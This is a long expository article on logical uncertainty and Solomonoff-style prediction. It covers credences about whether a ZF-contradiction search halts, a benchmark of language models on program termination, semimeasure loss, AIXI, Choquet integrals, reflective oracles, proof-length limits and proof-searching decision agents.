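| Model | F1 for terminating programs | F1 for non-terminating programs | Correct non-termination answers with a valid witness |
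|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 41% |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27% |

The competition's scoring heavily penalises wrong answers, so Sultan and colleagues also sampled ten answers per program and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. Scored this way, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than every specialised tool except the winner, PROTON. *CWM* (2025) reports a similar result on Python versions of such problems, where CWM and Qwen3 were right about 94% of the time when allowed to reason first.

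Memorised answers probably don't explain the results, since renaming the functions and variables made no difference. The models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. The rate of valid witnesses was low partly because the format is demanding. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid graph on 80% of first attempts, and on 87% it correctly stated which inputs make the program run forever.

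Stronger models now exist, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But a benchmark can only include programs with known answers, which excludes Antihydra and other open cases. High accuracy on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's prediction about an open case is right.

### Why these statistics say little about Z

People designed Z to halt exactly if ZF is inconsistent, so the credence that h is 1 should equal the credence that ZF is inconsistent. Many random programs run forever because they soon start repeating themselves or have no instruction to halt. Anyone who has read Z's instructions knows that neither is true of Z, so the high proportion of such programs is no reason to think that Z runs forever.

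The statistics also depend on the programming language. Calude and Stay point out that we can design a universal machine whose one-digit program 1 tests any conjecture we like, while every other program starts with 0. If program 1 runs Z, half of all sequences of coin tosses produce Z. Ω is then above 1/2 if Z halts and below 1/2 if it doesn't, so we need a credence about h before we can estimate Ω.

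Watching Z run would also give us very little evidence about whether it halts. Suppose Z uses an alphabet of 20 symbols and goes through all possible strings from shortest to longest, checking a trillion per second for a proof of a contradiction. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would still be checking strings 23 symbols long. Mathematicians have studied far longer proofs in set theory for over a century without finding a contradiction in ZF, which is much better evidence that Z never halts.

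We have a model of how Antihydra's balance changes from round to round, but no comparable model of how often a search through the consequences of plausible axioms reaches a contradiction. A credence about h therefore has to come mainly from reasons to believe that ZF is consistent, such as its success so far and the arguments for stronger axioms that imply its consistency. For c, we have no program to watch.

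## Probability lost to programs that stop predicting

Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, published in 1964, treats every program that prints a sequence of symbols as a hypothesis about the source of the data. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Such a program may fit all the data so far, but it predicts no next symbol, so its share of the probability goes to none of the possible next symbols.

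For example, suppose that one of three programs produces a sequence of 0s and 1s.

| Program | Probability | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | Prints 1s forever |
| B | 1/4 | Prints 0s forever |
| C | 1/4 | Runs Z, then prints 1s forever if Z halts |

The sequence has probability 1/2 of starting with 1 and 1/4 of starting with 0. The remaining 1/4 belongs to C, which never prints anything, although ZF does not prove that C prints nothing. If Z halted, C would print 1s, and the probability of starting with 1 would be 3/4.

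### Semimeasures and their loss

Let ν(x) be the probability that the sequence starts with the string x, so that ν is 1 for the empty string. An ordinary probability distribution has ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1), because a sequence that starts with x must continue with 0 or 1. A semimeasure only has to satisfy

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at x. In the example above, the loss at the empty string is 1/4.

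*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example with two symbols. The empty string has probability 1, and every other string x has probability 2^−(|x|+1), where |x| is its length.

| x | ν(x) | ν(x0) + ν(x1) | Loss at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 + 1/8 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/8 | 1/16 + 1/16 | 0 |

A program has these probabilities if it first tosses a coin, then runs forever without printing anything if the coin lands heads, or prints the results of further tosses if it lands tails. All the probability is lost before the first symbol.

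Wyeth and Hutter prove that every such semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences together. The loss at x is the probability that the sequence is exactly x. Here, the empty sequence has probability 1/2, and the infinite sequences have total probability 1/2.

The same missing probability appears in domain theory, which Claire Jones and Gordon Plotkin extended in 1989 to programs that toss coins. The probabilities of such a program's outputs can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that it yields ⊥.

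### Why non-terminating programs cannot be filtered out

Solomonoff's method lists all the semimeasures that programs can approximate from below, as they can Ω, and takes a weighted average of them:

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. They usually favour hypotheses with short descriptions. If a hypothesis has weight 1/1000, ξ always gives the data at least 1/1000 of the probability that the hypothesis does. This property, called domination, means that ξ eventually predicts almost as well as any hypothesis in the list.

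Averaging only the hypotheses that have no loss would be simpler, but a program that selected them would have to determine whether other programs always print another symbol. For C, this means determining whether Z halts.

No other computable predictor has no loss and dominates every computable probability distribution. If one existed, we could write a program that prints, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability below 0.6. The predictor would then give the first n symbols a probability below 0.6ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. But the hypothesis that this program produces the data gives them probability 1, so the predictor does not dominate it.

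Allowing loss avoids this problem. As *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains, the semimeasures that programs can approximate from below include some that dominate all the others. The average ξ is one of them. (Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting credences of a logical inductor dominate ξ too.)

### Loss as the chance that the sequence ends

If we take the hypotheses literally, the loss at x is the probability that the sequence ends after x. This matters for AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI uses a version of Solomonoff's average to predict what each action will lead to, takes the action that maximises its expected total reward, and then receives an observation and a reward. If the program behind its environment stops producing observations, AIXI takes no further actions.

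*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) therefore interprets the loss as AIXI's estimate of the probability of its own death. The paper proves that an agent maximising total reward behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step.

Wyeth and Hutter work out an example with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. A reward at step t has weight 2^−t.

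- An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
- An agent that always takes action 2 reaches the reward at step t with probability 2^−t, so this reward contributes 2 × 2^−t × 2^−t. The total is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

The safe policy is therefore better. But if we subtract 2 from every reward, the safe policy is worth −1 and the risky one 0, so the risky one is better. The choice changes because the value of ending stays at 0. If the interaction always continued, adding or subtracting a constant would not affect the choice. Martin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will take an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. If rewards are never negative, it avoids such actions as long as some alternative has a positive value.

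The agent can never observe its own death, which distorts what it learns. Suppose it gives equal credence to two hypotheses that make the same predictions, except that one includes a 10% chance of death at every step. Its credence in the dangerous hypothesis falls to about 26% after it survives 10 steps, and to about 0.5% after 50. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death approaches 0 along the path it actually takes, even if the true risk stays high. It may still expect to die if it took an action it has always avoided, such as jumping off a cliff.

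This reading treats a program's failure to produce another symbol as an event in the world. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the lost probability tends to match the actual chance of death.

### Loss as an error to correct by rescaling

We could instead assume that the sequence always continues and treat the loss as a defect of the predictor. Solomonoff's remedy is to divide the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum:

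P(next symbol is 1, given x) = ν(x1) / (ν(x0) + ν(x1)).

With programs A, B and C, the chance that the first symbol is 1 becomes 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. This amounts to ignoring C until it prints something. In the example with two actions, the risky policy would be worth 2, because the agent would expect a reward of 2 at every step.

Rescaling can improve predictions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before. For some of these sequences, whose other symbols follow no computable rule, the probability ξ gives to the repeated symbol keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. After rescaling, this probability approaches 1. So ξ eventually gives almost no probability to the wrong symbol, and the shortfall is almost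 entirely probability lost to programs that stop predicting.

A program can approximate ξ from below by running the hypotheses for longer and longer, but its estimates of the rescaled probabilities can go down as well as up. If A prints its first symbol before B does, the estimate for 1 starts at 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1 and falls to 2/3 once B prints 0. If C were the only hypothesis, the formula would give 0/0.

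Other ways to rescale can give different answers. Suppose we change B so that it prints a single 0 and then computes forever. Solomonoff's formula still gives the first symbol a 2/3 chance of being 1. But if we condition on the sequence continuing forever, only A remains, and that chance becomes 1. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability.

### Loss as ignorance, and the Choquet integral

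Wyeth and Hutter propose a different reading, on which the sequence continues but the hypothesis says nothing about how. With A, B and C, the chance that the first symbol is 1 is then at least 1/2 and at most 3/4. The semimeasure stands for every probability distribution that gives each set of infinite sequences at least as much probability as ν does. This collection is called the core of ν. It is an example of a credal set, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines as a closed and convex set of probability distributions. (Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member.)

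A set of distributions does not give a payoff a single expected value. Wyeth and Hutter obtain one from the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a payoff f that is never negative, the integral is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db,

where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that ν gives to the set of sequences on which f pays at least b. If f can be negative, we add

∫₋∞^0 [ν(f ≥ b) − 1] db.

For an ordinary probability distribution, the result is the usual expected value.

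Suppose a contract pays $3 if the first symbol is 1 and $1 if it is 0. It pays at least $1 on every infinite sequence, so ν(f ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 1. For b between 1 and 3, ν(f ≥ b) is 1/2, the probability ν assigns to the first symbol being 1. The integral is therefore $1 × 1 + $2 × 1/2 = $2.

This is also the lowest expected value under any distribution in the core, reached by assigning all the lost probability to 0. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that the Choquet integral always equals this minimum for bounded payoffs and semimeasures of this kind. Maximising the Choquet integral therefore means choosing the option whose lowest expected value over the core is highest.

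The three readings value contracts on the first symbol as follows, if a sequence that ends before its first symbol triggers no payment.

| Contract | Termination | Rescaling | Ignorance, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive $1 if it is 1 | $0.50 | $0.67 | $0.50 |
| Receive $1 if it is 0 | $0.25 | $0.33 | $0.25 |
| Receive $1 in either case | $0.75 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Pay $1 if it is 0 | −$0.25 | −$0.33 | −$0.50 |

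In the last column, the first two contracts are worth $0.75 in total when valued separately, but together they guarantee $1 because the worst case for one is the best case for the other.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives the same values as the termination reading if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. In that case, the worst continuation of the sequence gives a reward of 0 at every step, which has the same value as ending.

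The condition about 0 matters in the example with two actions, where the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. If predictions stop at step t, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at step t and every later step, which together are worth 2 × 2^−t. Predictions stop at step t with probability 2^−t, so these continuations add 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 to the value of the risky policy. This raises its value to 4/3, which makes it better than the safe policy. If we add 0 to the possible rewards, the risky policy's value falls back to 2/3, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

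### What a program can compute about these values

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the Choquet integral from below if the payoffs are non-negative and continuous, and if a program can approximate both the payoffs and ν from below. The same holds for the value of the best policy. As the program runs the hypotheses for longer, the guaranteed probabilities rise, and so does the worst case.

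Under the termination reading, estimates of value do not always approach the true value from below. If all rewards are negative, the estimate starts at 0, the value of ending immediately, and falls whenever further computation shows that the interaction continues. Approaching from below has limited practical benefit, because existing methods for approximating AIXI's choices only need estimates that converge, from either direction.

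A payoff is continuous if a long enough beginning of a sequence determines it almost exactly. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t at step t. The agent should claim it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

Bets on whether a search ever succeeds are not continuous either. Suppose we record a 0 for every step at which Z is still running and a 1 if it halts. A contract that pays $1 if a 1 ever appears pays nothing on the sequence of all 0s, but a 1 could still follow any finite run of 0s. The theorem therefore does not cover bets on h.

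Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The core gives a range of expected values, which other decision rules would use differently. They suggest that one might instead look for a philosophically justified way to rescale.

### Reflective oracles

Another way to fill in the missing probabilities is to use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one for programs that can toss coins. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability that program M outputs 1 is greater than p, for any fraction p from 0 to 1. M may call the same oracle. If M is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle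 may answer at random.

An oracle that can answer randomly avoids the usual contradiction. Suppose a program M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, M would make that answer wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. A fixed point theorem shows that some oracle handles all such questions at once, much as Brouwer's theorem provides the prices for a logical inductor.

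Fallenstein and colleagues use these oracles to model players who predict one another. In the game Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player simulates the other, neither simulation finishes. With a reflective oracle, each player can ask which action has the higher expected payoff, and the oracle's random answers make each play heads half the time. In general, the players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

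### How an oracle completes programs that never halt

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends the definition to programs that might not halt. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if it outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

Suppose a program picks A, B or C with the probabilities above and outputs the first symbol of the one it picked. The oracle must answer yes for p below 1/2 and no for p above 3/4. Its answers switch from yes to no somewhere between these values, and we can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the interval. Taking this point as the probability of 1 turns the semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution, which is the member of the core that the oracle selects.

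For C alone, the switching point can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If Z halted, the switching point would have to be 1, so a value below 1 would show that Z never halts. But the switching point may also be 1 for a program that never halts, so a value of 1 would not show whether Z halts.

Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem in a way that works with every such oracle. Their proof depends on another result, that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that, as with Demski's credences, a program can produce estimates of each answer that converge to the correct one. The program works as follows:

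1. At stage k, it considers only the first k questions and gives each a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2^−k.
2. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and rejects any set of answers that conflicts with their outputs so far.
3. It tries to extend the remaining answers to stage k + 1 by adding a question and making small adjustments. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another set.

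There are finitely many sets of answers at each stage, so the program eventually stops revising its choice at any given stage.

Suppose that a program could solve the halting problem with any reflective oracle. Using this particular oracle, it could also calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes to a question about the program itself. It could then do the opposite of the oracle's more likely answer. Since the program calculates the probability instead of asking the question, its output is not random. The oracle's answer must then be definite and correct, which contradicts the program doing the opposite.

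The 2016 definition allows an oracle to answer at random anywhere in the range that non-halting leaves open. Repeated searches may therefore find different switching points, which Leike and colleagues average. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, require a single switching point for each symbol. They also require the switching points for all the symbols to add up to 1, which lets the method work with any finite number of symbols. They prove that some oracle that meets these requirements is also limit-computable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to model agents that predict their own and one another's actions.

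### A predictor with no loss

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) considers all the probability distributions that come from completing programs with a fixed reflective oracle. At least one of these distributions is a predictor that dominates all the others and loses no probability to programs that stop predicting. No computable predictor has both properties. The diagonal argument fails here because a program that queries the oracle about the predictor may get a random answer when the probability in question exactly equals the query's threshold.

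Kusum proves that this predictor can learn rules that cover only part of a sequence, such as "every second symbol repeats the one before". The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's probabilities everywhere else. This hypothesis also belongs to the collection, so the predictor dominates it and cannot keep doing worse on the symbols that the rule covers. This argument does not work for Solomonoff's original average, because a hypothesis that copies the average's probabilities need not be in its list.

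The result also covers rules that give only a range for the probability of the next symbol, such as "between 0.6 and 0.7". If such a rule is correct and its shortest description has K bits, the expected number of predictions that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 35 × (K + C), where C is the same for every rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that Solomonoff's rescaled average learns rules that determine certain symbols exactly, but whether it also learns rules that give only the probabilities of those symbols is still an open question.

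## Limits on proof length

Reflective oracles answer questions that no program can answer, and coherent credences require certainty about everything a theory proves. But a person or a computer has to stop searching for proofs at some point. We can model this by limiting the length of the proofs a reasoner can use.

### What a reasoner knows at budget N

We say a reasoner with budget N knows a statement if it has a ZF proof of at most N symbols. There are finitely many strings that short, so a program can list everything the reasoner knows. A statement is open at budget N if the reasoner knows neither it nor its negation.

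A reasoner may know two statements without knowing what follows from them. To prove ψ from φ and "φ implies ψ", we write out both proofs and then add ψ. Pudlák notes in *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) that the resulting proof is about as long as the two proofs combined. So a reasoner limited to proofs of 1,000 symbols may know φ and "φ implies ψ" from proofs of 900 symbols each and still not know whether ψ is true.

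At a fixed budget, an independent statement looks the same as one with an enormous proof. Compare these two sentences:

- G: "This sentence has no ZF proof."
- G′: "This sentence has no ZF proof of at most a googol symbols."

G is independent of ZF, but ZF proves G′. If G′ had a proof of at most a googol symbols, ZF could verify that proof and so refute G′, which would make ZF inconsistent. G′ is therefore true. ZF can prove it by checking every string of at most a googol symbols, but any such proof is itself longer than a googol symbols. A reasoner who checks every proof of up to a trillion symbols finds no proof or disproof of either sentence.

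A reasoner has no formula for when to give up searching for a proof. If a program could calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, we could decide whether any statement is a theorem by searching up to that limit, which no program can do. If ZF is consistent, it also can't be used to prove that even one statement has no ZF proof, because that would amount to proving ZF's consistency within ZF.

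### Hacking's account of possibility

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the laws of probability should be based on what is possible as far as a person knows. On this view, a contradiction remains possible for someone who has not worked out that it is one. A Dutch book shows that a person is irrational only if they know enough to see that the bets guarantee a loss.

At budget N, a reasoner can divide its credence among all the ways of labelling statements true or false that don't conflict with what it knows.

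For example, if 1601 were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is just over 40. Suppose each line of a proof divides 1601 by a prime, as in "1601 = 37 × 43 + 10", and that after dividing by all twelve primes up to 40 we may write "1601 is prime". Without spaces, the twelve divisions take 149 symbols and the last line takes 11.

| Budget | What the reasoner knows | Permitted credence that 1601 is prime |
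|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing about 1601 | 0 to 1 |
| 100 | Each of the twelve primes leaves a remainder | 0 to 1 |
| 160 | 1601 is prime | 1 |

A reasoner with a budget of 100 may therefore assign the claim a credence of 0.5, but one with a budget of 160 may not. A bookmaker with the larger budget could buy a $1 bet on the claim for 50 cents and be certain of a profit, but a reasoner with a budget of 100 could not discover this.

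Budgets also resolve a puzzle from LessWrong. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 that the googolth digit of π is odd. Either "odd" or "even" is false, and a false mathematical statement implies everything, including that you will win $1 billion. A bet on the digit therefore seems to be worth at least $500 million. But deriving the $1 billion from the false answer requires refuting that answer, and the refutation is far too long for your budget. Anyone who could complete the derivation would also know the digit and would give the false answer a credence of 0.

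### Gaifman's limited coherence

At budget 100, the reasoner knows twelve facts that together show that 1601 is prime. If it could combine known facts without using any of its budget, its credence would have to be 1 even at budget 13, which is enough for each division on its own.

Gaifman's 2004 proposal makes such assumptions explicit. The reasoner has credences in a limited set of sentences, and they need to be coherent only with respect to a limited set of inferences. A credence of 0.5 in "1601 is prime" is incoherent if the set of inferences includes the one from the twelve divisions to that sentence, and acceptable otherwise.

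Limiting the sentences matters because even truth tables become too large to use. A table for ten unrelated statements has 1,024 rows, but one for 300 has 2^300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When a new sentence or inference becomes relevant, the reasoner adds it and may have to revise its credences. Gaifman accepts that such credences shift with context.

### Degrees of incoherence

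Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane keep the full standard of coherence and measure how far a person falls short of it. A bookmaker chooses bets at prices the person considers fair. In one version, the degree of incoherence is the largest loss the bookmaker can guarantee the person will suffer, divided by the total stakes.

Someone with a credence of 0.5 that 1601 is prime will sell a $1 bet on it for 50 cents. Because 1601 is prime, they are certain to lose 50 cents, so their degree of incoherence is 0.5. With a credence of 0.9, it would be 0.1. Someone who prices a $1 bet on "Z halts" at 30 cents and a $1 bet on its negation at 60 cents is guaranteed to lose 10 cents on total stakes of $2, so their degree of incoherence is 0.05.

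Unlike Hacking's rule, this measure can favour some credences in an open statement over others. If your credence that the googolth digit of π is odd is p, your degree of incoherence is 1 − p if the digit is odd and p if it is even. The larger of these two values is smallest when p = 0.5.

However, people often cannot calculate their own degree of incoherence. For example, a credence of 0.5 in Goldbach's conjecture, taken alone, has a degree of incoherence of 0.5 if ZF settles the conjecture and 0 if it does not.

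### How stronger axioms shorten proofs

What a reasoner knows at a given budget also depends on its axioms. In 1936 Gödel announced that moving to a stronger system not only makes new theorems provable but also shortens the proofs of some old ones by more than any computable function can describe. Pudlák gives a simple proof of a similar result by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. Applied to ZF with the added axiom "Z never halts", it runs as follows:

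1. Suppose there were a computable limit on the savings. That is, suppose that whenever a theorem of ZF has a proof of n symbols with the new axiom, it has a proof of at most f(n) symbols without it, where f is computable and increasing.
2. For any statement φ, "Z never halts or φ" has a short proof with the new axiom, because its first half is the axiom. We can calculate the length n of this proof.
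3. A program could therefore decide whether ZF alone proves "Z never halts or φ" by checking all proofs of up to f(n) symbols.
4. ZF proves this statement exactly when ZF with the axiom "Z halts" proves φ. The program would therefore decide what ZF with "Z halts" proves. But that theory is consistent and includes arithmetic, so no program can do this.

It follows that, for some n, a theorem of ZF can be proved in n symbols with the new axiom but needs more than 10↑↑n symbols without it.

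The same argument works if we instead add the false axiom "Z halts", and it works for both CH and its negation. So the fact that an axiom shortens proofs is no evidence that it is true.

### Proving that there is no short contradiction

For any number n, ZF can prove that no ZF proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols. The obvious method is to check every string up to that length, but the number of strings is exponential in n (Freund and Pakhomov, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, 2017). In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether much shorter proofs exist. Pudlák showed in 1986 that they do, with lengths polynomial in n.

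The shorter proofs use definitions of truth. ZF can define truth for statements up to any given complexity, but not for all statements in its language at once.

1. A proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols.
2. ZF can define truth for formulas of that complexity, and the definition has a length polynomial in n.
3. ZF proves that the axioms of that complexity are true and that the rules of proof lead only from truths to truths.
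4. Every line of a proof of at most n symbols is therefore true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, no such proof ends with it.

Friedman and Pudlák proved that the shortest proof always has more than n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) explains that the argument uses a sentence like G′, with n in place of a googol. This sentence has no proof of n symbols or fewer, but it has a short derivation from the statement that no proof up to a somewhat greater length ends in a contradiction. That statement must therefore also need a long proof.

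A theory that proves the consistency of ZF avoids this limit, because it only has to substitute n into a general theorem.

| Method | Length of the proof |
|---|---|
| Check every string | Exponential in n |
| Define truth in ZF | Polynomial in n |
| Use ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal | Roughly proportional to the number of digits in n, plus a constant |

Timothy Chow's mailing-list message *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* calls the polynomial bound "perhaps philosophically not so interesting", because someone who finds a theory's proofs convincing presumably already accepts that the theory is consistent. The bound should not reassure a sceptic either. If ZF were inconsistent, Pudlák's construction would still work but would prove some false statements, whereas checking every string would eventually find the contradiction.

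Pudlák conjectures that for every theory there is a stronger one such that the weaker theory has no polynomial-length proofs that the stronger one cannot derive a contradiction in at most n symbols. This would imply that P ≠ NP, so proving it is likely to be extremely difficult. But adding an unprovable axiom does not always make the proofs long. Freund and Pakhomov give the example of "slow consistency", a weakened form of the statement that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove slow consistency, but it has polynomial-length proofs that PA and slow consistency together cannot derive a contradiction in at most n symbols.

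### Bounded versions of h

Let hₙ be 1 if ZF proves a contradiction in at most n symbols, and 0 otherwise. Every hₙ is 0, and ZF proves this separately for each n, so a coherent reasoner must be certain that each hₙ is 0, whatever its credence about h.

A reasoner with a limited budget knows that these numbers are 0 only up to some n. The best lower bound on proof length applies to systems that let us name an object once we have proved that it exists. In such a system, a proof that hₙ = 0 needs at least a constant times n/(log n)² symbols. So a reasoner that uses ZF cannot rule out contradictions very much longer than the proofs it can write.

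A contradiction of at most n symbols also has at most n + 1 symbols. If the reasoner can make this inference, its credence that hₙ = 1 must not fall as n grows, and must never exceed its credence that h = 1. Suppose its budget settles hₙ for n up to a million. It could then have these credences:

| Statement | Coherent reasoner | Bounded reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| hₙ = 1 for n = 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| hₙ = 1 for n = 10^12 | 0 | 0.2% |
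| hₙ = 1 for n = 10^100 | 0 | 0.7% |
| h = 1 | 1% | 1% |

The coherent reasoner assigns its entire 1% to models in which the contradiction has a nonstandard length, whereas the bounded reasoner assigns most of its 1% to contradictions of ordinary, finite length, which is closer to what people mean when they doubt a theory. The mathematician Edward Nelson, for example, was looking for a contradiction that people could read. In 2011 he announced a proof that PA is inconsistent, then withdrew it within days when others found an error.

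Raising the limit on proof length removes some of these doubts, and someone who accepts that an inaccessible cardinal exists can remove them all with one fairly short proof. But raising the limit never restricts the credence that c = 1, because ZFC does not settle CH.

### Feasible numbers

A reasoner can also work with an inconsistent theory without ever meeting a contradiction. Rohit Parikh published the first and most influential example in 1971, a theory about "feasible" numbers, meaning those that we could actually count to. Pudlák describes a simple version, which adds three axioms to ordinary arithmetic:

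- 0 is feasible.
- If x is feasible, so is x + 1.
- The number T is not feasible, where T is a tower of 2^100 twos.

(Ordinary induction does not apply to the new word "feasible", since otherwise we could prove at once that every number is feasible.)

These axioms contradict one another, because we could start with 0 and use the second axiom T times, but there are shorter proofs. Call x safe if adding x to any feasible number gives a feasible number. If x is safe, so is 2x, because we can add x twice. Since 1 is safe, k doublings show that 2^k is safe, and therefore feasible. Repeating the idea with more elaborate properties shows that towers of twos are feasible.

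Even so, any contradiction needs on the order of 2^100 symbols, which a computer writing a trillion symbols per second would take about 40 billion years to print. To see why, suppose there were a much shorter contradiction. A standard method, cut elimination, turns it into a direct proof without lemmas. This proof may be enormously longer, but it still uses the second axiom for fewer than T numbers, so there is some number below T for which it never uses the axiom. If we interpret "feasible" as "no larger than that number", every axiom instance in the proof is true, and true statements cannot lead to a contradiction.

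A program that searched this theory for contradictions would eventually halt, whereas Z never does, but nobody could tell them apart by watching them run. We only know that Parikh-style theories are inconsistent because a short proof in ordinary mathematics shows that a contradiction exists without writing it out. Nobody has found such a proof for ZF.

### Whether credence should depend on the budget

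The main objection to these accounts is that they make credence depend on how a reasoner writes proofs as well as on the statement itself. Changing the notation can lengthen a proof from 160 symbols to 161, and so change which credences are permitted under a budget of 160 symbols.

This effect is limited for the most common proof systems. Pudlák explains that a proof in one can be translated into another with at most a polynomial increase in length. But proofs can be vastly longer in systems without lemmas, or with different axioms for the same subject. For example, Gödel–Bernays set theory, which has classes as well as sets, proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC. Let t be a tower of n twos. Gödel–Bernays can prove that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with at most t symbols, and the length of this proof is polynomial in n. ZFC's shortest proof of the same statement has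 at least t^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Two reasoners with the same limit on proof length could therefore know very different things, even if their theories prove the same statements about sets.

Defenders of bounded credences can reply that a reasoner's credences should depend on what it has worked out, just as they depend on what it has observed. Someone who has divided 1601 by the twelve primes below its square root and found no divisor should be more confident that it is prime than someone who has just heard the question.

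This reply justifies a dependence on reasoning that someone has done, but not on the length of the shortest proof, because short proofs can be very hard to find. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, the smaller of which ends in 3, and publishes the product. Multiplying the two primes proves the claim "this number has a factor between 1 and its square root that ends in 3" in roughly 100,000 symbols. By the definition above, a reasoner with a budget of a million symbols knows this claim. But someone who cannot find the primes could reasonably have a credence of about 1/4, since a large prime can end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Hacking's account allows this credence because it depends on what the person actually knows, and a limit on search time would allow it too.

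Neither version determines what to believe about open statements. Hacking's rule permits a credence of either 0.001 or 0.5 that the googolth digit of π is odd. In 1993 Doron Zeilberger imagined that mathematicians would publish "semi-rigorous" results, each with a probability that it is true and an estimate of what it would cost to become certain. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017), which models fair bets on unproved statements, comments that such probabilities would be inherently subjective.

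## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

A reasoner with limited resources sometimes has to act before it can settle the question that matters to it. Decision theorists have studied an agent that chooses by searching for proofs about what each action would lead to. The agent's choice is the output of a program, so it is also a term that may or may not reduce, and the agent can try to prove things about it.

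### The basic agent

Let A be the agent's program and U the program that computes its payoff. U runs A to find out which action A takes. A knows the text of both programs and works as follows, where L is a limit on proof length:

```
A:
    for every string of at most L symbols:
        if it proves "if A = a, then U = u" for some a and u,
            record the pair (a, u)
    if there are no recorded pairs, return the default action
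    otherwise, return the action with the highest recorded u
```

Without the limit, A would have infinitely many strings to check before it could compare payoffs, so it would never act. U needs A's output, so it would never halt either. Both terms would denote ⊥, like z. The limit guarantees that the search ends, and the default gives A something to return if the search finds nothing.

Suppose that A can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and that it cares only about money:

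```
U:
    if A = 5, return 5
    if A = 10, return 10
```

The statement "if A = 10, then U = 10" has a short proof from the last line of U. If L is large enough for this proof, A takes the $10. To see why, let (a, u) be the recorded pair with the highest payoff, so u is at least 10. A takes action a. Since both programs halt, a consistent theory cannot prove a false statement about their outputs, so the actual payoff is u. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* gives a similar argument for an agent that proves lower bounds on its payoff.

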